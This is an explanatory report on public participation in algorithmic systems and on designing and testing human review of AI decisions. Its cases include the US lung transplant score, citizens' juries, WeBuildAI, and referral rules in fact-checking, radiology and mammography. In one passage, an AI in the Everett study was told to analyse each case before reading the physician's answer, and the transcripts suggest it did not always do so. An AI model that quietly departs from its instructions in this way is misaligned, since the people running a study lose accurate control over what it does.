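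A committee can have influence and still make an organisation look better than it deserves. The West Midlands panel's annual report lists praise from official and independent bodies, and cites the 2024 study as evidence that the panel is a national model. It does not mention that the panel's chair led the study, or that Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically recorded whether the police had followed the committee's advice. They recommended keeping such a record for every project and publishing it where appropriate. Residents could then see how often the police followed advice to give up something they wanted, such as the suspect data. Green's proposal would go further by requiring agencies to win public approval before using an algorithm, so that residents or their elected representatives could refuse the project.

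## Does involving affected people change AI systems or their results?

Involving affected people can change what a system does. Patients, clinicians and members of the public helped set the weights in the formula that ranks Americans waiting for a lung transplant, and death rates on the waiting list fell after the formula came into use. It is much harder to show that their involvement caused the fall, because much else about the system changed at the same time. The transplant network's board later altered the formula without asking the public first.

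### From consultation to a veto

Participants have the least power when an organisation asks for their comments but is free to ignore them. They have more if they work alongside the designers, and more still if their answers go into the system as numbers. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a committee of citizens who set parameters of an algorithm that divides public money among local projects. A binding vote gives participants the decision. A veto lets them stop a system, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can with surveillance technology. *Power to the People?* (2022) also counts refusing to take part as a form of participation.

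When affected people are involved matters as much as how much power they have. They can help decide whether to build a system, what it should aim for, which of its errors are worse, and how someone can appeal. Loan applicants have less influence when they vote on the wording of a refusal letter than when they object to the model while it can still be changed.

People who handle complaints can help at any of these points. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), municipal staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups mapped a decision system that a municipality uses to carry out its policies. The researchers chose the ombudsmen and civil-society groups because they protect citizens from harm by public services. They speak for the people affected but may not be affected themselves.

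### How comparisons became weights

Until March 2023, donor lungs in the United States were offered first to patients within a fixed distance of the donor. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that a very sick patient 251 nautical miles away could rank behind a less urgent one at 249. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced these boundaries with a single score out of 100. The score is a fixed formula, but half its points come from statistical predictions of how long a patient would live over the next year without a transplant and over the five years after one.

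In 2020 the network asked people how much each factor should count. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that 196 people compared six factors two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose one respondent compares only three factors. She gives urgency a 3 over survival after the transplant, survival a 3 over a short journey for the organ, and urgency a 5 over a short journey. Each row of the table shows how strongly she prefers one factor to the others. The cube root of the product of the three numbers in a row gives that factor's average strength, and dividing this average by the sum of all three averages gives the factor's weight.

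| | Against urgency | Against survival | Against short journey | Average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Short journey | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

Her answers are slightly inconsistent. She rated urgency three times as important as survival, and survival three times as important as a short journey. That implies urgency is nine times as important as a short journey, but she said five. The method calculates a ratio of about six.

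The network combined everyone's answers, and its lung committee used the results as a guide when choosing which weights to test in simulations.

| Factor | Public exercise | Adopted, in use from 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
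| Having been a living donor | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement (mainly distance) | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The clearest influence was on the balance between urgency and survival. The old score had counted urgency twice as heavily as survival, but respondents weighted the two about equally, and so did the final formula. Some also wrote that one year was too short to judge survival after a transplant, which was one of the committee's reasons for counting five years instead.

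A weight means little until one knows how the formula turns a patient's condition into points. If *d* is the number of days a patient would be expected to live over the next year without a transplant, the formula adopted in 2021 gives:

urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24

A patient under 18 gets 20 points for age. If a 15-year-old would survive the whole year without a transplant, an adult who differs only in age and urgency needs 20 urgency points to match the 15-year-old's score, which means an expected survival of about 24 days.

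Few respondents could have had this in mind when they compared "medical urgency" with access for children. They made 16 comparisons in an average of eight minutes, or 30 seconds each. The committee had more help, because staff showed it how to convert weights into "exchange rates" between factors, according to OPTN (2020).

### Transplants and deaths under the new score

In simulations, 435 people died on the waiting list under the old rules and 260 under the adopted weights. But each of the six sets of weights in the final round of simulations led to between 231 and 280 deaths, so most of the improvement came from replacing the old boundaries, not from the choice among these weights. The board had committed to that change in 2018, before the public exercise began.

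The simulations also suggest that the respondents' preferred balance might lead to more deaths on the waiting list. There were 260 such deaths under the adopted weights, compared with 231 when urgency still counted double and everything else was the same. The share of recipients who died within two years of a transplant was slightly lower under the adopted weights, at 23.4% compared with 23.7%. People who care about long survival could reasonably accept that exchange, and the two-year figure excludes any later benefit. Participation here helped to decide whose lives the system should favour, rather than simply making it save more lives.

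The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports that early studies of the score in real use found higher transplant rates and lower death rates on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after a transplant. The network's one-year report, OPTN (2024), cautioned that it was still early and that changes in behaviour or clinical practice could affect the system. In *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report that the adult death rate rose from 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 to 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the rise may be temporary, because the new system quickly removed the sickest patients from the list when it started. The supply of donor lungs also grew over this period, so comparing results before and after the change can't isolate the effect of the score, let alone the effect of the people who helped to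 design it.

The new score also had a fault that lowered the transplant rate for patients with blood type O, who are about half of those waiting. The exercise had asked people how much hard-to-match biology should count overall, but experts had built the scale that assigned points to each blood type. The network corrected those points in September 2023. By October 2025, death rates on the list had fallen for type O patients too, but their transplant rate had risen less than other patients' (OPTN (2025) compared two years of data from before and after).

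Patients can help find such faults if they see the results. At a committee meeting in May 2025, a patient representative asked why the network did not separately track people who need a second transplant. Staff replied that this could be considered in a later report, according to OPTN's summary of the meeting.

### A change made before the public could comment

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that hospitals and organ-recovery groups were increasingly departing from the ranking when placing lungs. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* that such departures were associated with medically complex lungs going to less urgent patients. The board asked the lung committee for changes that would make the ranking easier to follow, and one option was to give more weight to distance.

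All the committee's members were uncomfortable making any change yet because the departures were already falling. They voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that raising the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15% would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on a change. The board approved the increase by 30 votes to 2, according to the minutes (OPTN, 2025). In the 2021 simulations, the same increase added nine deaths on the waiting list, though the approved version uses a different distance scale.

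The board acted under an emergency procedure that let it take public comments afterwards. But OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) shows that the new weights did not apply until May 2026, almost six months after the vote, which would have been long enough to consult the public first.

In February, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups wrote to ask why the board had overridden its experts and whether the public would get a say. The comment period ran until 3 July, after the change had taken effect. ISHLT (2026), the international society for heart and lung transplant specialists, strongly opposed the change and objected that the board had not waited for modelling the committee had requested. But one doctor supported the change, writing that any departure from the ranking is "fundamentally inequitable" to those waiting.

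Patients had a good deal of influence on the first version of the formula but no veto, so the board could alter the result whenever its priorities changed. It did cut the other factors by the same proportion, which kept the balance between urgency and survival that respondents had wanted.

### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury gives people more time than an online exercise. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries held in England in February 2019, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made it less accurate. They voted on three imaginary systems in four settings.

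| Setting | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, jurors reasoned that a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a working kidney. In criminal justice, they wanted an offender to learn what to change, and they worried that the data were biased and that an unexplained decision would be hard to challenge. Even in criminal justice, 21 of the 36 jurors chose a system that gave up some explanation to gain accuracy.

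The witnesses may have influenced the difference. In the health settings, they included a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other two, jurors heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts who would use the system, but not from a rejected job applicant or a defendant. The choice was also artificial, since a simple model that people can understand is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

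The results are still a reason not to let professionals speak for patients. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the survey did not ask them to give up accuracy for it. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* reports survey experiments in which members of the public faced that trade-off and also put accuracy first.

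The juries affected policy by influencing guidance on explaining AI decisions published by the ICO, which had helped to pay for the juries. The juries did not design a working system, so they can't show whether patients or defendants would do better under the rules the jurors preferred.

A court could use the same method to assess how bad it is to jail someone needlessly, a question the Utah bail trial left open. A jury could judge this after hearing from both crime victims and people who had been detained, and the court could then choose a cut-off that fits the jury's judgment.

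### Models that vote on food donations

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project, let participants influence individual decisions without reviewing each one. It grew out of work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food and chooses which of hundreds of organisations should receive each donation. The system uses a model of each participant's preferences. When a donation arrives, each model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule called the Borda count combines the rankings, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains.

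With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. Suppose three models rank a church pantry first, a shelter second and a school last, while two rank the shelter first, the school second and the pantry last. The shelter wins with seven points, against six for the pantry and two for the school. Most of the models ranked the pantry first, but none ranked the shelter last. The rule favours compromises, which may suit a charity that needs to keep the support of its donors, volunteers and recipients.

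The outcome also depends on whose preferences are modelled. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which gives an early description of the system, lists a few dozen voters: representatives of donor and recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and the charity's employees, but not the people who eat the food.

*The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI and a similar project as evidence that participation can bring an algorithm's results closer to local values. It also reports that participants were more inclined to trust an AI tool when they understood how and why it used certain data. These are effects on design and trust, not on outcomes such as the amount of food wasted or the number of families going without food. An algorithm could match its participants' values perfectly without improving either outcome.

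### Reviewers design their own job

An AI system also affects its reviewers, because it changes their work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people, in four groups of three, who had marked university tests in psychology or computer science. Each group first checked an AI's marking of 82 answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer, and later designed on paper a better screen for the job.

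Most participants began by re-marking every answer themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt bored or useless. One participant had a better experience by focusing on preventing students from being wrongly failed, which gave the work a purpose. But a reviewer who looks only for harsh marking will miss marks that are too generous, and in a hospital or a bank both kinds of error can do serious harm.

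The participants asked for a clear statement of their responsibilities, information about the AI's weaknesses, work that made a difference, and contact with other reviewers. Three of the four groups wanted to see the AI's confidence level, and a participant in the fourth wanted to start with the marks that had the lowest confidence. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark because having it encouraged them to go through every answer. One group added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with colleagues, and another added a penguin that danced when a student did well.

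Some of these ideas could conflict with good review. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may be pleasant to work with but could increase bias. Removing the accept button would also be a poor choice where reviewers are legally expected to consider each case, as in the ICO's draft guidance. The workshops did not test whether any of the designs helped reviewers catch more errors. Marking is also much safer than the tasks doctors and judges review, and the students whose marks were at stake did not take part.

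### Who takes part, and what they get for it

Participation takes time, and critics object when an organisation treats that time as free labour. The simplest remedy is payment, and the British jurors each received £500 for their five days, plus £25 for expenses. Payment also helps people who could not otherwise afford to take part, but it does not give them control. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* argues that people who contribute parts of an AI system have a legitimate claim on how others use it, but its researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally. The paper also suggests that a system could weight people's votes by how much they had contributed. This would reward effort but give little say to someone who is badly affected and has no time to help.

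Panels can also be unrepresentative. The juries' organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants to match the population on age, sex, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched opinions, so that 64% of the jurors were uncomfortable with more automated decisions beforehand, the same share as in a national survey. Even so, the two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the middle of three options, while Manchester's votes split equally among all three. An organisation that had held only one jury could have misjudged what the public wanted.

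The lung exercise was open to anyone, and 44% of participants worked at transplant hospitals. The network also calculated the weights with each group of respondents counted equally, so that professionals would not dominate. This could not correct for people missing from within a group. Patients made up 31% of respondents, but most had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had. Those still waiting had the most to lose from a lower weight on urgency, and some may have been too ill to fill in a form.

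Consultation is least useful after the main choices are made. *The Right to AI* warns that people tire of taking part when repeated consultations lead to nothing. By late June 2026, nearly 350 people had used a form on the Lung Transplant Foundation's website to comment on a formula already in use. If they see no response, they may not comment again.

Two remedies take little effort. An organisation can tell participants what happened to their contribution. The budget project described in *Komitee Equal Shares* gives each voter a receipt that lists how the algorithm spent their share of a virtual budget. An organisation can also set an expiry date for any decision it makes without consultation. The new lung weights, for example, lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces them after considering the comments.

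Neither remedy would make the public trust a system more. In 2024, 4,713 adults spent time on the lung waiting list, many times the number who had helped set the formula's weights, and most patients will never attend a workshop or serve on a jury. Other patients' involvement gives them good reason to trust the formula only if those patients held similar views and the network acted on them.

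## How should a review process be designed and tested?

The best-supported way to improve human review is to have reviewers check only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. A larger share of the outputs they check will then be wrong, and they will have fewer chances to overturn correct ones. There is less evidence on other choices, such as whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, and it is sometimes contradictory, so an organisation also needs to measure how its own reviewers perform.

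### Which cases to refer

Suppose an AI is right in 95% of 10,000 cases, and its reviewers have a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 4%. The reviewers are 15 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. But the AI produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, so they would need to be more than 19 times as likely for review to reduce the total number of errors. The table compares reviewing every case with reviewing only the 2,000 cases where the AI is least certain.

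| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 2,000 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy in the reviewed cases | 95% | 80% |
| Errors fixed | 300 | 240 |
| Errors created | 380 | 64 |
| Final accuracy across all 10,000 | 94.2% | 96.8% |

The 8,000 unreviewed cases still contain 100 errors. Reviewing them would fix 60 of these but spoil 316 correct outputs.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a rule for when an AI should refer fact-checking decisions to people. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and 1,501 people judged statements with this estimate on the screen. People did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident, partly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Under the rule, the AI therefore decided whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people judged the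 other statements.

In a second experiment with new participants, this rule gave the right answer 74.9% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, and people who judged every statement with its help were right 72.3% of the time. Hiding the AI's estimate on the referred statements made almost no difference, so the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI.

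*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar division for mammograms. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (RSNA, 2025) describes a later Dutch test on stored images, in which the AI was certain about 38% of examinations. If the AI had decided those alone and two radiologists had read the rest, screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under standard double reading, with about the same number of recalls. The AI alone would have made about 19% of the recalls. The lead researcher, Sarah Verboom, suggested that women might find the approach more acceptable if radiologists checked those recalls too.

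These projections assume that people judge referred cases as well as ordinary ones. They may not, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. Reviewers may also change their standards when more of the cases they see contain problems. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read 758 mammograms without AI, half of them from women with cancer. They detected 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. The radiologists who first read the same images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, had detected 61% and cleared 98%. The study radiologists were different people and could not see earlier mammograms, which may explain some of the gap.

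A similar change could cancel the benefit of referral. If reviewers became suspicious enough to change 15% of the correct outputs among the 2,000 doubtful cases, they would create 240 errors, as many as they fix by catching 60% of the wrong ones.

Referral can also make reviewers act too little. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for patients with breathing failure. On a set of conditions where nearly all the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right choice 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing these predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw that message withheld necessary treatment significantly more often than they had without AI,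 even though they had all confirmed beforehand that the message did not mean the patient was healthy.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), an earlier experiment with conservation data, found more encouragingly that people became more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred to them but were not shown its prediction. Because results differ between experiments, an organisation should test its referral message on its own reviewers.

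It also needs a reliable measure of the AI's uncertainty. Verboom warns that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so her team used a separate uncertainty score. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which medical models rarely declined to answer when it mattered clinically. It is therefore worth checking some of the other cases too. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for American food benefits. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also reviewed some of the others.

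### Judging before or after seeing the AI

A reviewer who records an opinion before seeing the AI's output cannot have copied it from the AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, suggests this order for tasks that are not urgent. The best direct test did not find that it made decisions more accurate, though it might reduce reviewers' anchoring on the AI's output.

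Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's analysis of written cases either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI's own average score was higher than either group's, so its influence usually helped. The order could matter more with a weaker AI.

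Judging first also shows what the AI changed. The physicians who judged first scored 75% before they saw the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital could collect the same information by asking for a first opinion in a random sample of cases, which would take less time than asking in every case.

The AI also has to judge each case independently of the physician. Everett and colleagues instructed their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggest that it did not always do so. It is safer to have the AI answer before showing it the physician's answer.

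### What to show the reviewer

Warnings about individual outputs can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, but researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for the advice on each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

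In the earlier Pakistani trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, so the cues may recover roughly half of such a loss, though the two trials used different models. The newer trial could not separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The traffic light changed the display but also added a check on the advice, since its rating was the average from three more language models made by different developers. That check might be less useful against a mistake that all of the models tend to make.

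The form of the AI's explanation also affects reviewers' accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or its step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The other two formats produced no significant gain.

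The list of five diagnoses was the most misleading. When both the AI's leading diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed the diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two formats. A list may look as if the AI has already considered the alternatives.

Step-by-step reasoning may have helped partly because the advice that came with it was more often correct. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave only a diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list. In cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for correctness still favoured it.

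A simple display of the AI's confidence can be enough. In the fact-checking experiment, people were as accurate with three levels of confidence (72.5%) as with exact probabilities (72.3%). They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. Spending less time on those statements is sensible if the confidence figures are accurate, but dangerous if they are not.

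### Time and authority

No study gives a review time that would suit every task. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues timed double reading of a mammogram at 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it, while an earlier study they cite recorded 63 seconds without AI and 72 with it. An organisation can instead try two or three time limits and see how the catch rate and false override rate change. Referring only some cases to reviewers leaves more time for each one. Reviewing 10,000 cases for five minutes each takes 833 hours, whereas reviewing 2,000 cases for 15 minutes each takes 500.

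Reviewers also need to be able to use their authority without being punished. The EDPS describes Polish employment offices where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly pursued welfare recipients for debts, management wanted staff to process many notices, and many staff processed them without proper review.

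The EDPS recommends giving reviewers clear instructions on when to override, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and protection from being made scapegoats. If a reviewer misses an error, managers should ask whether the workload, the display or the alert settings made the mistake likely. These recommendations rest more on cases than on trials, but they are reasonable because a reviewer who is afraid to override will have a catch rate near zero.

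### Adding a second reviewer

The EDPS also discusses the "four-eyes principle", in which a second person checks a decision. The second reviewer can judge independently or see the first reviewer's decision, which saves time but makes anchoring more likely. The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements, and the choice of rule can matter more than the extra reviewer. The table uses the earlier example and assumes that each reviewer has a 60% catch rate and a 4% false override rate, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

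| Who can override the AI | Net errors removed, 2,000 least certain cases | Net errors removed, all 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 176 | −80 |
| Either of two reviewers | 211 | −325 |
| Two reviewers who agree | 141 | 165 |

When the AI is usually right, requiring both reviewers to agree before overriding it prevents most false overrides. When the AI is often wrong, letting either reviewer override it catches more errors, but in this example the second reviewer's 2,000 extra reviews add only 35 correct decisions.

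A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers miss the same things. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Human reviewers may also tend to miss omissions, since a missing allergy test is harder to notice than a wrong one. Litvak did not count false alarms, which also accumulate as an organisation adds reviewers.

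### Planted errors and blind re-review

An organisation can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. Airport security uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS, the software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they spotted them. In a hospital or bank, someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before they affect anybody.

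If reviewers correct 120 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. Obvious errors will make reviewers look better than they are, so the AI's own past errors are a good source, and the sample should include omissions. Planting too many errors could make reviewers more suspicious than usual, as seems to have happened to the radiologists whose list was full of cancers. At a cautious rate of one planted error in every 50 cases, reaching 200 would take 10,000 cases.

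Blind re-review can measure the false override rate. Experts judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the reviewer's decision. The sample must include both overrides and cases where the reviewer agreed with the AI. If the experts confirm that 1,000 of the AI's outputs were correct and the reviewers had changed 40 of them, the false override rate is 4%, plus or minus 1.2 points.

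The small margin around the false override rate matters more than the larger one around the catch rate, because it applies to so many correct outputs. In the example, full review of 10,000 cases removes an estimated −80 errors, but with these sample sizes the plausible range is about −200 to +40. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false override rate, so an organisation that can do more testing should usually use it to measure that rate more precisely.

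The experts will make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 3% of correct outputs, then in a sample of 1,000 with only 50 real errors, they will mark about 28 correct outputs as errors. Having two experts judge each case, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces this problem. But no expert can say whether a detained defendant would have reoffended, so blind re-review of such predictions can check only whether the reviewer used the file properly.

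### Running a randomised test

An organisation can compare a reviewer with the AI without running an experiment if experts can establish the right answer. It saves the AI's output before review, then checks both that output and the final decision against the right answer. It needs to randomise when the outcome depends on the decision, as when a hospital wants to know whether review makes patients healthier. The hospital would let the AI's output take effect without review in a random share of cases, where this is safe and lawful. Utah, for example, could have chosen at random which prescription renewals a physician checked first.

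Testing whether AI helps reviewers is harder, because the same person makes many decisions. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss the Dane County bail trial, in which the judge saw the risk score in every other case. A judge who wanted to treat all defendants consistently might have ignored the score even when it was shown, and the trial would then have underestimated the effect of showing it every time. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less after seeing many high-risk warnings or many errors. These effects are possible, but not established. A check of the Dane County data found no sign that one case affected the next, though it may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

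Randomly assigning reviewers, rather than cases, to work with or without the AI keeps each reviewer in one condition, but simply comparing the two groups can still hide how reviewers' behaviour changes with repeated use of the AI. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with such changes. They propose randomly assigning reviewers to always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop using it at different times.

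Suppose reviewers who never use the AI are 80% accurate. Those using it for the first time are 86% accurate, long-term users are 83% accurate, and long-term users who have just lost it are 76% accurate. The AI raises accuracy by 6 points at first, but habit cuts that gain to 3. Long-term users also become 4 points less accurate without the AI than reviewers who never used it. A two-week trial would have shown the 6-point gain but not the loss of skill.

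This design needs enough reviewers to fill all the groups, and the AI must not change during the test. If there are only a few reviewers, comparing those who always have the AI with those who never do gives a more precise estimate of the overall effect. In either design, 20 reviewers who each decide 500 cases provide much less information than 10,000 independent decisions would.

The test should track outcomes for the people affected and count missed problems separately from needless interventions. Average accuracy alone would have hidden the undertreatment that Jabbour and colleagues found. The test should also compare results across groups. The Dutch mammography AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, so a weakness in how radiologists handle referred cases would affect those women most. The organisation should also record delays, staff time and successful appeals.

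### When to redesign, automate or withdraw

An organisation should decide how it will respond before it sees the results, or it may find reasons to keep whatever it has already bought. In the table, "best" means the least total harm and cost.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Human-with-AI is best | Keep the process and continue measuring it |
| AI-alone is best, but reviewers improve some kinds of case | Redesign the process so that they review only those |
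| AI-alone is best even after a redesign | Automate, if the law allows, and keep appeals and audits |
| Human-alone is best | Withdraw the AI |

Redesigning the review process is worth trying before automation if the process is at fault, for example when reviewers catch many errors with ten minutes per case but few with two. Automation becomes more attractive as the AI improves. In the mathematical model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who weigh the AI's advice perfectly always improve the result. But people who treat the advice as new evidence when it largely repeats what they already know do worse than the AI alone once it is capable enough. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI is more capable than they are.

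Agarwal and colleagues estimated how close their fact-checking task is to that point with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. Full automation would be right 86.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% if people reviewed every statement with the model's help and 86.7% under the best referral rule. That rule would send 13.9% of the statements to people, or roughly 40 reviews for each additional correct answer. They based these figures on how people had responded to GPT-4o in 2024 and did not test the new model on anyone. Forty reviews may not be worthwhile for a trivia statement, but they could easily be for a cancer diagnosis or a prison sentence.

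The organisation may also have to withdraw an AI whose average results are good, for instance if it repeatedly harms one group and neither reviewers nor a new threshold can prevent this. If the AI has a serious fault, the organisation should suspend it immediately, even if the trial is unfinished. When the developer updates the model, the organisation has to measure the two rates again, because reviewers who knew the old model's mistakes may not recognise the new one's.
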